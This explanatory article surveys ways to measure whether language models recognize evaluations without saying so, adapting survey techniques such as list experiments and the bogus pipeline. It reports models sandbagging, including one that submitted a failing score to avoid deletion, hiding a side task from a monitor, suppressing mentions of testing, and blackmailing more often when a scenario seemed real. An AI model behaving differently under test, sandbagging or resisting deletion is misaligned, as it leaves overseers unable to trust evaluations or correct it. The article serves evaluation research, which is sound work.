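# Indirect methods for detecting whether a model knows it is being evaluated

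## Unspoken awareness of a test, and how surveys measure what people conceal

Before a large language model is released, its developer and often outside testers run evaluations, which are sets of prompts or simulated situations that show what the model can do or how it tends to behave, for example when a user asks for something harmful. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards. They are useful only if the model behaves in ordinary use, called deployment, much as it did in the test.

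Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that the present interaction is a test and not ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first anecdote to Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, which suggested during a retrieval task that an out-of-place prompt had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". This awareness was verbalized, meaning that the model put it into words. Such remarks can appear in a model's answer or in the reasoning that many current models write out beforehand. Awareness is unverbalized when the model states it in neither place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines this a little more strictly, as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to produce any words acknowledging it.

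Recognizing a test distorts the results only if the model changes its behavior in response. Li and colleagues point out that in a test of behavior, a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat. A tester who suspects awareness therefore cannot simply lower the score to correct it, because neither the size nor the direction of the error is known. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a model that computed all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, describes the case with the highest stakes,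 in which a system that is both deceptive and aware of being tested could look benign in every evaluation and act differently once deployed.

A model could also recognize every test and behave the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for its Claude models, under which a model may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. Testers cannot assume invariance, however. In January 2026 Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the models verbalized so much awareness of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic printed Apollo's statement in the model's system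 card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model.

### Why the count of mentions is only a floor

The usual way to measure evaluation awareness is to have a second language model, the judge, read the reasoning text and flag any statement that the situation looks like a test. This method misses cases where the model recognizes the test but doesn't say so. Let *a* be the share of rollouts (complete responses sampled from a model for a given prompt) in which the model recognizes the test, and *s* the share of those in which it says so. If the model never mentions a test without recognizing one, the rate of mentions is *m = a × s*. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, *m* cannot exceed *a*. When *m* falls from one model to the next, the cause may be a drop in *a* or in *s*.

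The best-known example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body. It had three working days to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research in a simulated AI company. It also recorded how often the model mentioned being in an evaluation, and how well the model could distinguish the Institute's simulations from real deployment data when prompted to. Anthropic's system card gives the results alongside those for two earlier models.

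| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognizes a single interaction as an evaluation, when prompted | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The bottom two rows suggest that Opus 4.6 was more aware than Opus 4.5, although the top row alone would suggest it was far less aware. If the middle row were the true *a*, Opus 4.5 would have mentioned the test in about 88% of the cases it recognized (11.0 out of 12.5) and Opus 4.6 in about 5% (2.3 out of 45.5). That assumption is too generous, for a reason explained below, but it shows how large a change in *s* a modest-looking mention rate could hide.

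The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% may partly reflect a greater readiness by Opus 4.6 to answer "evaluation". These figures are the share of tests that each model called tests, and the Institute's summary doesn't report how often the models wrongly called real conversations tests. A model that answered "evaluation" every time would score 100%. When a model has to choose between two conversations, guessing scores 50% however suspicious the model is. Scores on that task also rose, though by less, from 72% to 80%, so Opus 4.6 probably did distinguish tests from real conversations better than its predecessor.

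Mention rates also depend heavily on the test. The Institute saw mentions in 2.3% of interactions with Opus 4.6, while Apollo saw enough of them with early versions of the same model that it gave up. Models that write no reasoning before they answer almost never mention a test, whether or not they recognize it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that such models verbalize awareness less than 1% of the time, though their behavior does not clearly suggest that they are unaware.

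The rate at which a model mentions being tested is a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test only if each mention implies recognition. Donnelly and colleagues used a judge to check the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The judge found talk of being under evaluation in 9.5% of the responses. Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot, for instance by trying to talk it past its safeguards, so not all of these mentions are necessarily mistakes. But a model can clearly mention tests when no developer is running one.

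### Three things that go by one name

Some of the confusion about how aware a model is of being tested comes from figures that measure different things. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) treat a model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment separately from its propensity to do so.

Recognition when asked is an ability, which the tester measures by showing the model an interaction, asking whether it was a test, and scoring the answer. The 45.5% figure measures this ability. Donnelly and colleagues describe the question as coming after the interaction, and they object that a separate question cannot reveal whether the model had recognized the test while working on the original prompt. Someone who has just watched a film can often say, if asked, which scenes were shot in a studio, even if they never thought about it during the film. The middle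 row of the table therefore cannot substitute for *a*.

The symbol *a* was supposed to stand for recognition that is active while the model answers, meaning that the model represents the situation as a test during the rollout, whether or not anybody asks. Spontaneous mentions and probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations, both give partial evidence of this recognition.

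A newer figure, from the work behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is related to this second quantity. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the rollouts of one pre-release test. As worded, that would include rollouts in which the model raised the possibility and then dismissed it. The figure does not measure accuracy or show that the model acted differently in those rollouts. 凤凰网 does not report how UK AISI decided that the model had considered the question. The 96% and the 2.3% do not show a trend, because they come from different models and count different things.

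The third quantity is recognition that changes conduct. According to cheema, Anthropic has tried to score it for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings tie the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In cheema's view, Anthropic left out what matters most to readers of its safety results, which is how far the awareness pushed the choices and in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because a model that grows more careful when it suspects a test could score the same 43% as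 one that grows more reckless. Other researchers study this quantity from outside, by comparing a model's behavior across matched situations that look more or less like tests.

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, even if it never considered whether it was being tested while answering. It may also recognize a test, change its behavior, and deny recognizing it when asked. This second possibility makes survey methods for measuring what people conceal interesting here.

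### Four reasons for silence

A rollout with no mention of testing is compatible with at least four different stories.

The model may be concealing what it knows. There is decent evidence that recent models could do this, but much less that they do it without being told to. In SHADE-Arena, a test suite that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6, testers instruct the model to carry out a harmful side task alongside its main task without looking suspicious to a monitor. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The UK AI Security Institute told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models managed this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In both experiments the models were following instructions, and the Institute gave no data on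 how often models withhold things in ordinary use.

Training may make a model less likely to mention that it is being tested, even if it still recognizes the test. Donnelly and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, then trained it further on reasoning that another model had edited to remove all mention of testing. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for models, the original model's reasoning noted that the prompt looked like a test question in 34.5% of responses. After training, that rate was 17.0%, but the section sign appeared in 99.7% of answers. A developer might produce a weaker version of this effect by accident. Anthropic says it tried to avoid directly influencing the content of Opus 4.6's reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model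 for good results. But a technical error caused that content to affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, and an earlier stage taught the model to imitate reasoning written by previous Claude models. Through that imitation, a model could pick up a habit of not mentioning tests with no motive behind it.

The reasoning text may also leave out what drove the answer. Models can do a good deal of work without writing it down. In the Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Noticing that a prompt has the format of a well-known exam is presumably much easier, and the model might have no reason to write it down.

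The last explanation for a model's silence is that it didn't suspect a test. Even when prompted, Opus 4.6 failed to recognize the Institute's single interactions as tests more than half the time. Unless it was also hiding its view when asked, it was silent in many of those cases because it hadn't recognized the test.

The four stories call for different responses from a tester, and a count of mentions cannot tell them apart.

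### Trading the individual answer for an honest average

Some people also conceal the truth in surveys when an interviewer asks directly whether they took illegal drugs last year or would object to a neighbor of another race. They give the answer that reflects well on them, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. Respondents under-report what others disapprove of and over-report what others admire, such as voting. A promise of confidentiality helps only to the extent that respondents believe it.

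Researchers who use indirect questioning seldom need to know about any one person. In a study of drug use, for example, they usually want to know the share of people who use drugs. They design the question so that no single answer reveals whether the respondent uses drugs, but the answers together still yield an estimate of the share. They hope this protection will lead people to answer honestly. An indirect estimate is noisier than a direct one from the same number of respondents. The main designs are the list experiment (also called the item count technique), randomized response, the crosswise model and the endorsement experiment.

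For a language model, the average would be taken over rollouts instead of people. This seems to suit the method, because the figures that developers and testers publish on evaluation awareness are mostly rates already, and a thousand more rollouts cost far less than a thousand more interviews. However, the tester can't identify the particular transcripts in which the model recognized the test.

It is much less clear whether the rest of the survey logic applies to models. The designs are meant for respondents who know the answer, deliberately conceal it, and understand that the format protects them. They might also get around a trained habit of not saying certain words, if the model can answer with a number or a letter. They offer little help if the model recognizes the test but has no way to report it, and if it doesn't recognize the test, a sound method should give an estimate near zero.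 Nearly all of this is still a proposal. Researchers have run a list experiment on models' moral views, but no published study appears to have used one on evaluation awareness.

An indirect question also adds text to what the model reads, so the objection Donnelly and colleagues make to direct questions, that asking alters the input, still applies. A survey design could make the model's answers about recognizing a test more honest without showing whether the model had recognized it before being asked.

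## Asking the model outright, or asking what the user wants

A tester can ask a model whether it recognized a test. This adds one message per rollout, requires no access to the model's internals, and gives an answer for each interaction. An indirect survey design cannot give answers for individual interactions and is noisier, so it is only worth using if it estimates the true recognition rate more accurately than asking directly.

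False positives are the best-documented error when testers ask models directly whether a conversation was a test. Many models answer yes for most conversations, including real ones. A model could also deny what it knows, as people sometimes do when asked directly about something embarrassing.

### How testers put the question

In the yes/no form, testers give the model a prompt, let it answer, and then ask whether the interaction was an evaluation or ordinary use. The answer can depend on the wording, so testers often word the question several ways and take the majority answer. Alternatively, they ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the interaction was a test, and average the replies. Probabilities distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 99% sure, while both would answer yes to the yes/no question.

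Both forms name what the tester is looking for. A third form asks what the user's real motivation was, without mentioning tests. A judge model then checks whether the reply mentions testing. The reply also contains reasons, so the tester can learn which features of the prompt revealed the test.

The tester can also ask about a conversation the model took no part in, by pasting the finished transcript into a single message and asking where it came from. This third-person version is convenient because the same transcripts can be shown to many models, and much of the published work uses it.

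### Real prompts that models call tests

A 2025 comparison of black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, tried these questions on the same prompts. Li and colleagues cite it for its finding that the methods disagree. The prompts came from 976 conversations that Needham and colleagues had assembled earlier that year, half from published benchmarks and half from real use. The comparison used only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the first user message, because a model often has little more than that when it decides how to act. The five models tested were GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B.

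On both the yes/no question and the probability question (where 0.5 or more counted as "test"), every model except GPT-5 Mini labeled most of the tests correctly but also labeled most of the real prompts as tests. Such answers barely separate the two groups, so a rate of "test" answers should be reported with the rate for comparable real conversations. The UK AI Security Institute left that second rate out of its summary for Claude Opus 4.6. Two earlier Claude models, however, seldom answered "test" even for the Institute's simulations, so the tendency to overcall must depend on the model, the wording or the material.

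The two questions ask for nearly the same thing, so their answers ought to match prompt by prompt. The author checked this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the share of prompts on which the answers to the two questions agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each is "test". The correction matters when a model calls most prompts tests. If each question yields "test" for 80% of prompts, chance agreement would be 68%, and actual agreement of 73% would give a kappa of only 0.16.

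That was in fact the kappa for gpt-oss-120b. It was 0.36 for DeepSeek R1, 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, 0.59 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random variation between answers could explain some of the disagreement, so the author collected 25 answers per prompt from GPT-5 Mini instead of five, but kappa showed no clear change. If GPT-5 Mini had a settled view of each prompt, at least one of the two questions often failed to elicit it.

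When asked about the user's motive, models labeled fewer prompts as tests, but they were no more accurate overall and did little better than guessing. In early trials, they labeled about 25% of the prompts as tests simply because the request to guess the user's motive looked like part of a test. Even after the judge was told to disregard that reason, it still appeared for about 5% of the prompts, usually alongside others.

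The reasons may be more useful than the rate, because a designer could start from them when trying to make a test look less like a test. The author sorted the reasons into 15 groups and discarded two that came from the motive question itself. The rest included moral dilemmas, programming exercises, artificial constraints on the answer and attempts to probe security.

The comparison also included two methods that don't question the model. In one, a judge read the models' reasoning and labeled almost every prompt as real use, including the tests, as one would expect if models seldom mention what they recognize. The other compared how likely the model's answer was to start with a word like "test" and with a word like "real". It gave no usable signal for most models, and its result for DeepSeek R1 was mostly noise because that model splits "Evaluation" into pieces, the first of which is the letter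 E. The author left out concept poisoning because it requires retraining the model first.

The author also ran the third-person version on two of the models, and the results differed from the first-person results about as much as repeated first-person runs differed from each other. Since a reader with no part in the conversation did about as well as the participant, the question may only measure how well a model classifies text, not what it recognized while it worked. The participant and the outsider might also agree because they pick up the same cues, so the result doesn't show that the participant had noticed nothing. But it supports Donnelly and colleagues' objection that a later question cannot reveal what was active earlier.

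### Telling tests apart without knowing how many there are

Direct questions look more effective on EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark. It contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, many of them long coding sessions in which the model works with tools. The model under study reads each transcript and answers questions from a pool of 20, of which 17 are direct and three rely on cues such as whether the interaction "feels like it emerged naturally".

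The authors choose the questions separately for each model. On a fifth of the transcripts, they try every combination of up to five questions, which makes 21,699 combinations, and keep the one that best separates tests from real use. A transcript's score is then the share of the *K* chosen questions on which the model answers "evaluation":

*P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K*

Each *v* is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment". The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the other nine models fell within that range. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. All three companies have since released newer models.

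A model can distinguish tests from real conversations well and still call most real conversations tests. Suppose it gives every test a 0.9 probability of being a test and every real conversation 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.5, it mislabels every real conversation, yet its AUROC is a perfect 1.0 because the tests always rank higher. AUROC measures how well a model separates tests from real use, not the share of interactions in which it believes it is in a test, which is what a survey method would estimate.

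The wording of the question also matters. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they had picked because they worked well for GPT-4.1. This lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model. The differences between single questions are much larger. GPT-5.4 was shown transcripts of software tasks from SWE-bench and office tasks from GDPval, two well-known benchmarks. When asked whether the motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance, it chose measuring performance at most 5% of the time. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time.

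One GDPval task asks for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and warns that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the warning as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too. GPT-5.4's view is defensible, and a request with a practical purpose can still be part of a benchmark. But a tester who asked GPT-5.4 only about the user's motive would conclude that it fails to recognize nearly all of these tests. Asking what the user wants is different from asking whether the task is a test, so testers shouldn't substitute the first question for the second.

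Li and colleagues also found that the answers depend on which model wrote the replies in the transcript. They had six models judge how test-like real coding sessions looked, using sessions from each of the six. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like, and which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should explain none. When the researchers kept only the user's first message and let the judging model write its own reply, the tasks from the Claude sessions looked the most test-like, so the style of the original replies had outweighed the content of the tasks. They advise comparing a model's tests with real conversations from its own family. Where those are lacking, they standardize the scores within each group of conversations and blend a tenth of the adjusted score into the original, which raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07.

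This procedure is a fair baseline for indirect methods. For 1,000 transcripts, it takes 20 questions on 200 of them and at most five on the other 800, or about 8,000 short calls. The paper treats the result as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. It states two assumptions, that asking does not inflate the scores and that the model answers honestly. If asking does inflate the scores, the result is still an upper bound, only a looser one. But a dishonest model could score below its true awareness, and the paper says that neither it nor any earlier work has tested for this.

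### When the question creates the belief

A measurement is reactive if taking it changes what it measures. Psychologists had this worry about measuring awareness long before language models. Zanna (1970) cites Staats's 1969 objection that questionnaires about what subjects noticed during a conditioning experiment may produce awareness as well as measure it.

A little algebra shows why this matters for a rate. Let *a* again be the share of rollouts in which the model recognized the test before anyone asked. Let *r* be the share of the remaining rollouts in which the question itself leads the model to conclude that it was a test. Let *h* be the share of cases with that belief, however it arose, in which the model reports it. If the model never says yes without believing it, the rate of yes answers is

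*d = h × [a + (1 − a) × r]*

Suppose *d* is 40%. If the model always reports its belief, *a* could be 40%, with the question having no effect, or 10%, with the question creating the belief in a third of the remaining cases. *a* could also be 80% if the question never creates the belief but the model admits it only half the time. Indirect survey designs try to raise *h*, but they don't address *r* because they also ask the model a question.

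The most direct evidence that *r* can be large is that models classified 25% of prompts as tests because of the motive question. Using AUROC partly avoids this problem, because a question that raises suspicion equally for every transcript doesn't change their ranking. But a question might raise suspicion more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests. Li and colleagues note that measuring this would require a question that doesn't prime the model at all, which a prompted method cannot supply.

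The length of a questionnaire can also reveal that it is a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave models a standard 100-item personality test and varied the number of items per prompt, starting a new session for each batch. With 20 items per prompt instead of one, GPT-4's answers made it look more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and less neurotic. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Going from one item to ten shifted GPT-4's scores by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18.

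The paper attributes the shift to the models inferring that they were being evaluated. After five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. A second experiment is more persuasive because it holds the number of items fixed. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey, its answers to single items shifted about as much as if it had seen five items at once.

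Still, a model can recognize a personality survey without believing that someone is judging its answers. It may just have imitated how people usually fill in such forms. Rewording every item in the reverse direction cut the shift for GPT-4 by about half, so some of it depended on phrasing. The models tested are also old. But the warning still applies to any survey design on evaluation awareness, because a list of items to count, or an instruction to consult a random number before answering, looks even less like ordinary use than a plain question does.

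A model's direct answer can still be informative about its behavior. Anthropic researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was being tested during a scenario in which it could resort to blackmail. It blackmailed in 6% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested, and in more than half of those where it concluded that the situation was real. This supports asking, though the model may have drawn the distinction it acted on only because it was prompted to consider the question.

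A model may give a false answer without hiding anything, which complicates the factor *h*. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes putting yes/no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and to a version trained to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers. One question was whether the model had been trained to exploit specific flaws of this kind. The self-reports were too unreliable for real audits, and the trained version may have been unable to detect its own objective. Those questions were about training, though, and a model asked about its present situation can at least reread the context.

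### People who knew and did not say

Experimental psychologists have a similar problem. They often mislead participants about the purpose of a study, because people who know what a researcher is looking for may change their behavior. Afterward, they ask participants a series of questions, called a suspicion probe, to find out who saw through the deception, and many researchers exclude those participants' data.

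To check whether people answer such probes honestly, several researchers had an accomplice posing as a fellow student tell participants about the study before it began. In Levy's 1967 experiment, 1 of 16 participants later admitted having received information. McMillen and Austin (1971) and Nichols and Maner (2008) got no admissions. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini (1998) had an accomplice give away the answer to the task, and 1 of 81 participants admitted knowing it. Newberry (1973) found that between 30% and 80% lied, and that people confessed more readily on a questionnaire than to an experimenter. Golding and Lichtenstein (1970) also found little honesty, but more when they told participants that the scientific integrity of the study depended on their answers. Wuebben, Straits and Crowle (1982), in *Confession of prior knowledge about experimental procedures*, sum up the earlier work by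 calling subjects typically dishonest on this point.

Most of these figures count people who admitted to a tip-off, which also exposes whoever gave the tip. That reason to stay silent doesn't apply to a model that recognizes a test on its own. A later experiment with psychology students scored awareness of the deception separately from admission of the tip. An accomplice told 69 students that the personality profile they were about to receive would be fake. Afterward, 36 of them (52%) showed clear awareness of the deception in their answers, but few admitted to the tip. Offering extra course credit for naming the study's true purpose brought out more awareness but fewer admissions. The 52% is the closer comparison for models, though it may understate honesty because some students may not have listened to the accomplice or believed the story.

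*Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes a case in which participants discovered a deception without a tip from an accomplice. Seven students in a pilot study received false feedback on a task. When the experimenter left the room, they compared their results, against instructions, and worked out that the feedback was false. The psychologists learned this from the eighth "participant", a graduate student standing in for someone who had canceled. The experimenter later announced that the study had involved deception and asked three times whether anyone had been suspicious, but nobody said they had been. Six of the seven had also answered earlier questions as though they still believed the feedback.

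The seven students were in one room and could see each other keeping quiet, so their silence counts as little more than a single observation. Taylor and Shepperd suggest that the students kept quiet to hide their disobedience, to be good subjects and not spoil the experiment, or because they feared looking foolish if they were wrong. Of these motives, the wish to be a good subject is the most likely to have a counterpart in a model. Developers train models to be cooperative, and a model may stay within a scenario for the same reason it follows other instructions.

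There is less evidence that people make the opposite error, reporting suspicion they didn't have during the experiment. Some participants who report suspicion behave as though the deception had worked, which could mean that the probe itself planted the suspicion. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* reports no evidence of this effect. But the Association for Psychological Science notes that after decades of use, nobody has verified experimentally that suspicion probes work, so the size of either error is not well established.

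The accomplice design would be easy to adapt to models. A tester could put a tip in the material a model reads, run the scenario, and ask afterward whether the model had known. Because the tester planted the knowledge, the share of honest answers would directly estimate *h*, at least for knowledge acquired this way.

### Claiming that a machine can check the answer

Psychologists have also tried to get more honest answers to direct questions by persuading people that lying is pointless. *The Bogus Pipeline* (Jones and Sigall, 1971) starts from the premise that nobody wants a machine to second-guess them. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant and falsely claims that the apparatus measures true attitudes. The participant then predicts what the machine will show, and the researchers take the prediction as the honest answer.

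The method depends on convincing participants that the machine works. In one experiment, students had given their views on marijuana in a questionnaire earlier in the semester. The experimenter used those answers to announce matching "readings" over headphones, then asked whether they sounded accurate. Most students said yes, and often expressed amazement. In another experiment, a hidden accomplice moved the needle to match answers the participant had just written down, and the experimenter invited the participant to try to fool the machine.

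Jones and Sigall report that people attached to the device were readier to express negative feelings, for instance toward Black people or people with physical disabilities. They concede they don't know why. Fear of detection is one explanation, but the procedure might also just direct people's attention to their feelings. They also had no independent record of what anyone truly felt. Their evidence for the device is that answers look less flattering or fit a theory better, and one of the theoretical results failed to replicate.

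Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, pooled 31 studies and found a reliable average effect in the direction of less socially desirable answers. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output than when they merely answered questions while attached to it. *Unraveling honest responding*, a review of ways to reduce this bias, lists the drawbacks: 

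the procedure deceives people, it needs a laboratory, and the setting is unnatural. Behind it, according to *Unraveling honest responding*, lies the assumption that getting caught in a lie costs a participant more than admitting the behavior does.

No published study appears to have tried the bogus pipeline on a language model. A tester could tell the model that a probe is reading its activations, then ask it to predict the probe's verdict on whether it had recognized a test. The premise is more believable for a model than it was for students in 1971, since such probes exist. It is much less clear that a model would mind being caught. The announcement would also reveal beyond doubt that someone is studying the model, so the question would have to come after the behavior of interest, and *r* would probably rise. A model inclined to agree with the probe might also report recognition that never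 happened.

The lie could also make later models distrust testers. Aguinis and Handelsman, in *Ethical Issues in the Use of the Bogus Pipeline*, set out the case for and against deceiving human participants in this way. Experimenters can tell people the truth afterward, though some participants refused to believe that the machine was fake. A model learns nothing more once its session ends, but later models may train on the published study. They would then have reason to doubt even true statements about monitoring, and the promises of privacy that some indirect survey designs depend on. The strength of this effect is unknown. A tester can avoid the problem by running a real probe and describing its accuracy truthfully, which would also let the tester compare the model's prediction with the actual reading.

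Deception may not be the most effective way to get honest answers. In three experiments with a variant of the device, Hill, Dill and Davenport (*A reexamination of the bogus pipeline*) incidentally found that assuring people of their anonymity did more to encourage honest reports of sensitive behavior than the device did. The device may have been unnecessary when respondents were anonymous.

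## Using a list experiment to estimate how often a model recognizes a test

In a list experiment, each respondent reads a list of statements and reports how many are true, but not which ones. A random half of the respondents get a list with one extra statement, the sensitive item. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of respondents for whom the sensitive item is true.

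Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, describe the first list experiment in political science, from a 1991 American survey on race. Interviewers read one group a list of three things that might upset people: a higher gasoline tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and pollution by large companies. Another group heard the same three plus a black family moving in next door. Everyone said only how many of the things upset them, so someone who objected to the black family could answer "three" without revealing which three.

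### From two averages to a rate

The harmless statements are the control items, and most lists have three or four. If there are *J* of them, respondents with the short list can answer anything from 0 to *J*, and respondents with the long list anything from 0 to *J* + 1. The estimate is

*π̂ = (mean count with the sensitive item) − (mean count without it)*

*10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP, illustrates this with the question about neighbors. The averages were 2.37 and 1.95, a difference of 0.42, so an estimated 42% of respondents would be upset. That figure probably describes a subgroup, because Blair and Imai get only 6.8% from the same survey.

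The difference in average counts equals the true rate only under three assumptions. The first is that rollouts are assigned to the two lists at random, so that both groups would have given the same average count for the control items alone. This is easy with a model, since a program can randomly pick the list for each rollout.

Adding the sensitive item must also leave the count of control items unchanged. If it doesn't, the list has a design effect. Respondents don't need to be truthful about the control items, only consistent. A man who falsely denies caring about gasoline taxes doesn't bias the estimate if he would deny it with either list. But people may judge the items against one another, so a tax may seem trivial when the list includes something worse. Respondents may also lower their whole count toward zero to make it obvious that the sensitive item doesn't apply to them, as Blair,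 Coppock and Moor describe in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*.

Blair and Imai devised a statistical test for design effects. An extra item can raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged, so it should never make an answer of zero more common. In the 1991 survey, however, about 1.3% of the people who heard three items answered zero, compared with 3.0% of those who heard four. The test narrowly rejected the assumption of no design effects for the question about neighbors (*p* = 0.022, threshold 0.025). Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test often misses design effects when about half the respondents would say yes to the sensitive item, and it can miss effects that run in opposite directions and cancel out. A larger sample helps less than one might expect.

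The third assumption is that respondents count the sensitive item whenever it is true. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used two list experiments, points out that no statistical test can check this, because the researchers don't know the true answers.

### Choosing control items

*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) explains that a respondent's answer to the sensitive item stays hidden only if the count on the long list is between 1 and *J*. A count of *J* + 1 reveals that the sensitive item is true, and a count of 0 reveals that it isn't. A respondent for whom every item is true may therefore report one item too few, which is a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when only the sensitive item is true and hardly anyone would say yes to the control items. A count of 1 would then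 suggest that the sensitive item is true, so the respondent reports 0. Both effects make the estimate too low.

*List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2017) summarizes the usual remedy, which is to include one control item that is true of most people and one that is true of few. Including two items that are seldom true of the same person also helps, because it keeps the count away from its lowest and highest possible values and makes it vary less, which gives a more precise estimate. Blair and Imai recommend unambiguous items on which respondents hold strong opinions, because the sensitive item is less likely to influence those answers.

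*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides a good example of list design in a list experiment on AI use by online research participants. About 5% of the people with the short lists gave the maximum count, compared with only about 1% of those with the long lists. Blair and Imai's test found no sign of a design effect.

Respondents can also make mistakes without meaning to hide anything. Ahlquist points out that miscounting does no harm on average if it is equally large in both groups, but that random answers are not, because the longer list allows a higher number. Someone who picks a number blindly averages *J*/2 on the short list and (*J* + 1)/2 on the long one, a difference of half an item. If a share *u* of respondents in each group does this, the expected estimate is

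*(1 − u) × π + 0.5 × u*

where *π* is the true rate. With 10% of answers random and a true rate of zero, the list would report 5%. Blair, Chou and Imai (2019), in *List Experiments with Measurement Error*, warn that such errors mislead most when the sensitive trait is rare. Agerberg and Tannenberg (2021), in *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments*, likewise note that random answers can severely bias the estimate.

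Riambau and Ostwald (2020), in *Placebo statements in list experiments*, propose adding a placebo item, a statement that is false for practically everyone, to the short list. Both lists then have the same length, so random answers have the same average in both groups. If a share *u* of answers is random, the estimate still shrinks from the true rate *π* to (1 − *u*) × *π*, but random answers no longer inflate it when *π* is zero.

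### Three models and their moral views

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports what appears to be the only published list experiment on language models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, all of which now have successors. The prompt described the task as an academic survey and asked how many statements in a list the model agreed with.

Two of the four control items were true (the Earth goes around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two were false (two plus two is five, and the Earth is flat). The sensitive items were claims that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike and discrimination can sometimes be justified. Chupilkin added one sensitive item at a time and collected 100 rollouts per model with and without it, shuffling the statements each time. Another condition added a placebo item, that the Sun rises in the west.

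Adding the placebo made no detectable difference to any model's count. Adding the statement about mass surveillance raised the count for all three models. The statements about torture, discrimination and a nuclear strike also raised Sonnet's and Gemini's counts but barely changed GPT-5's.

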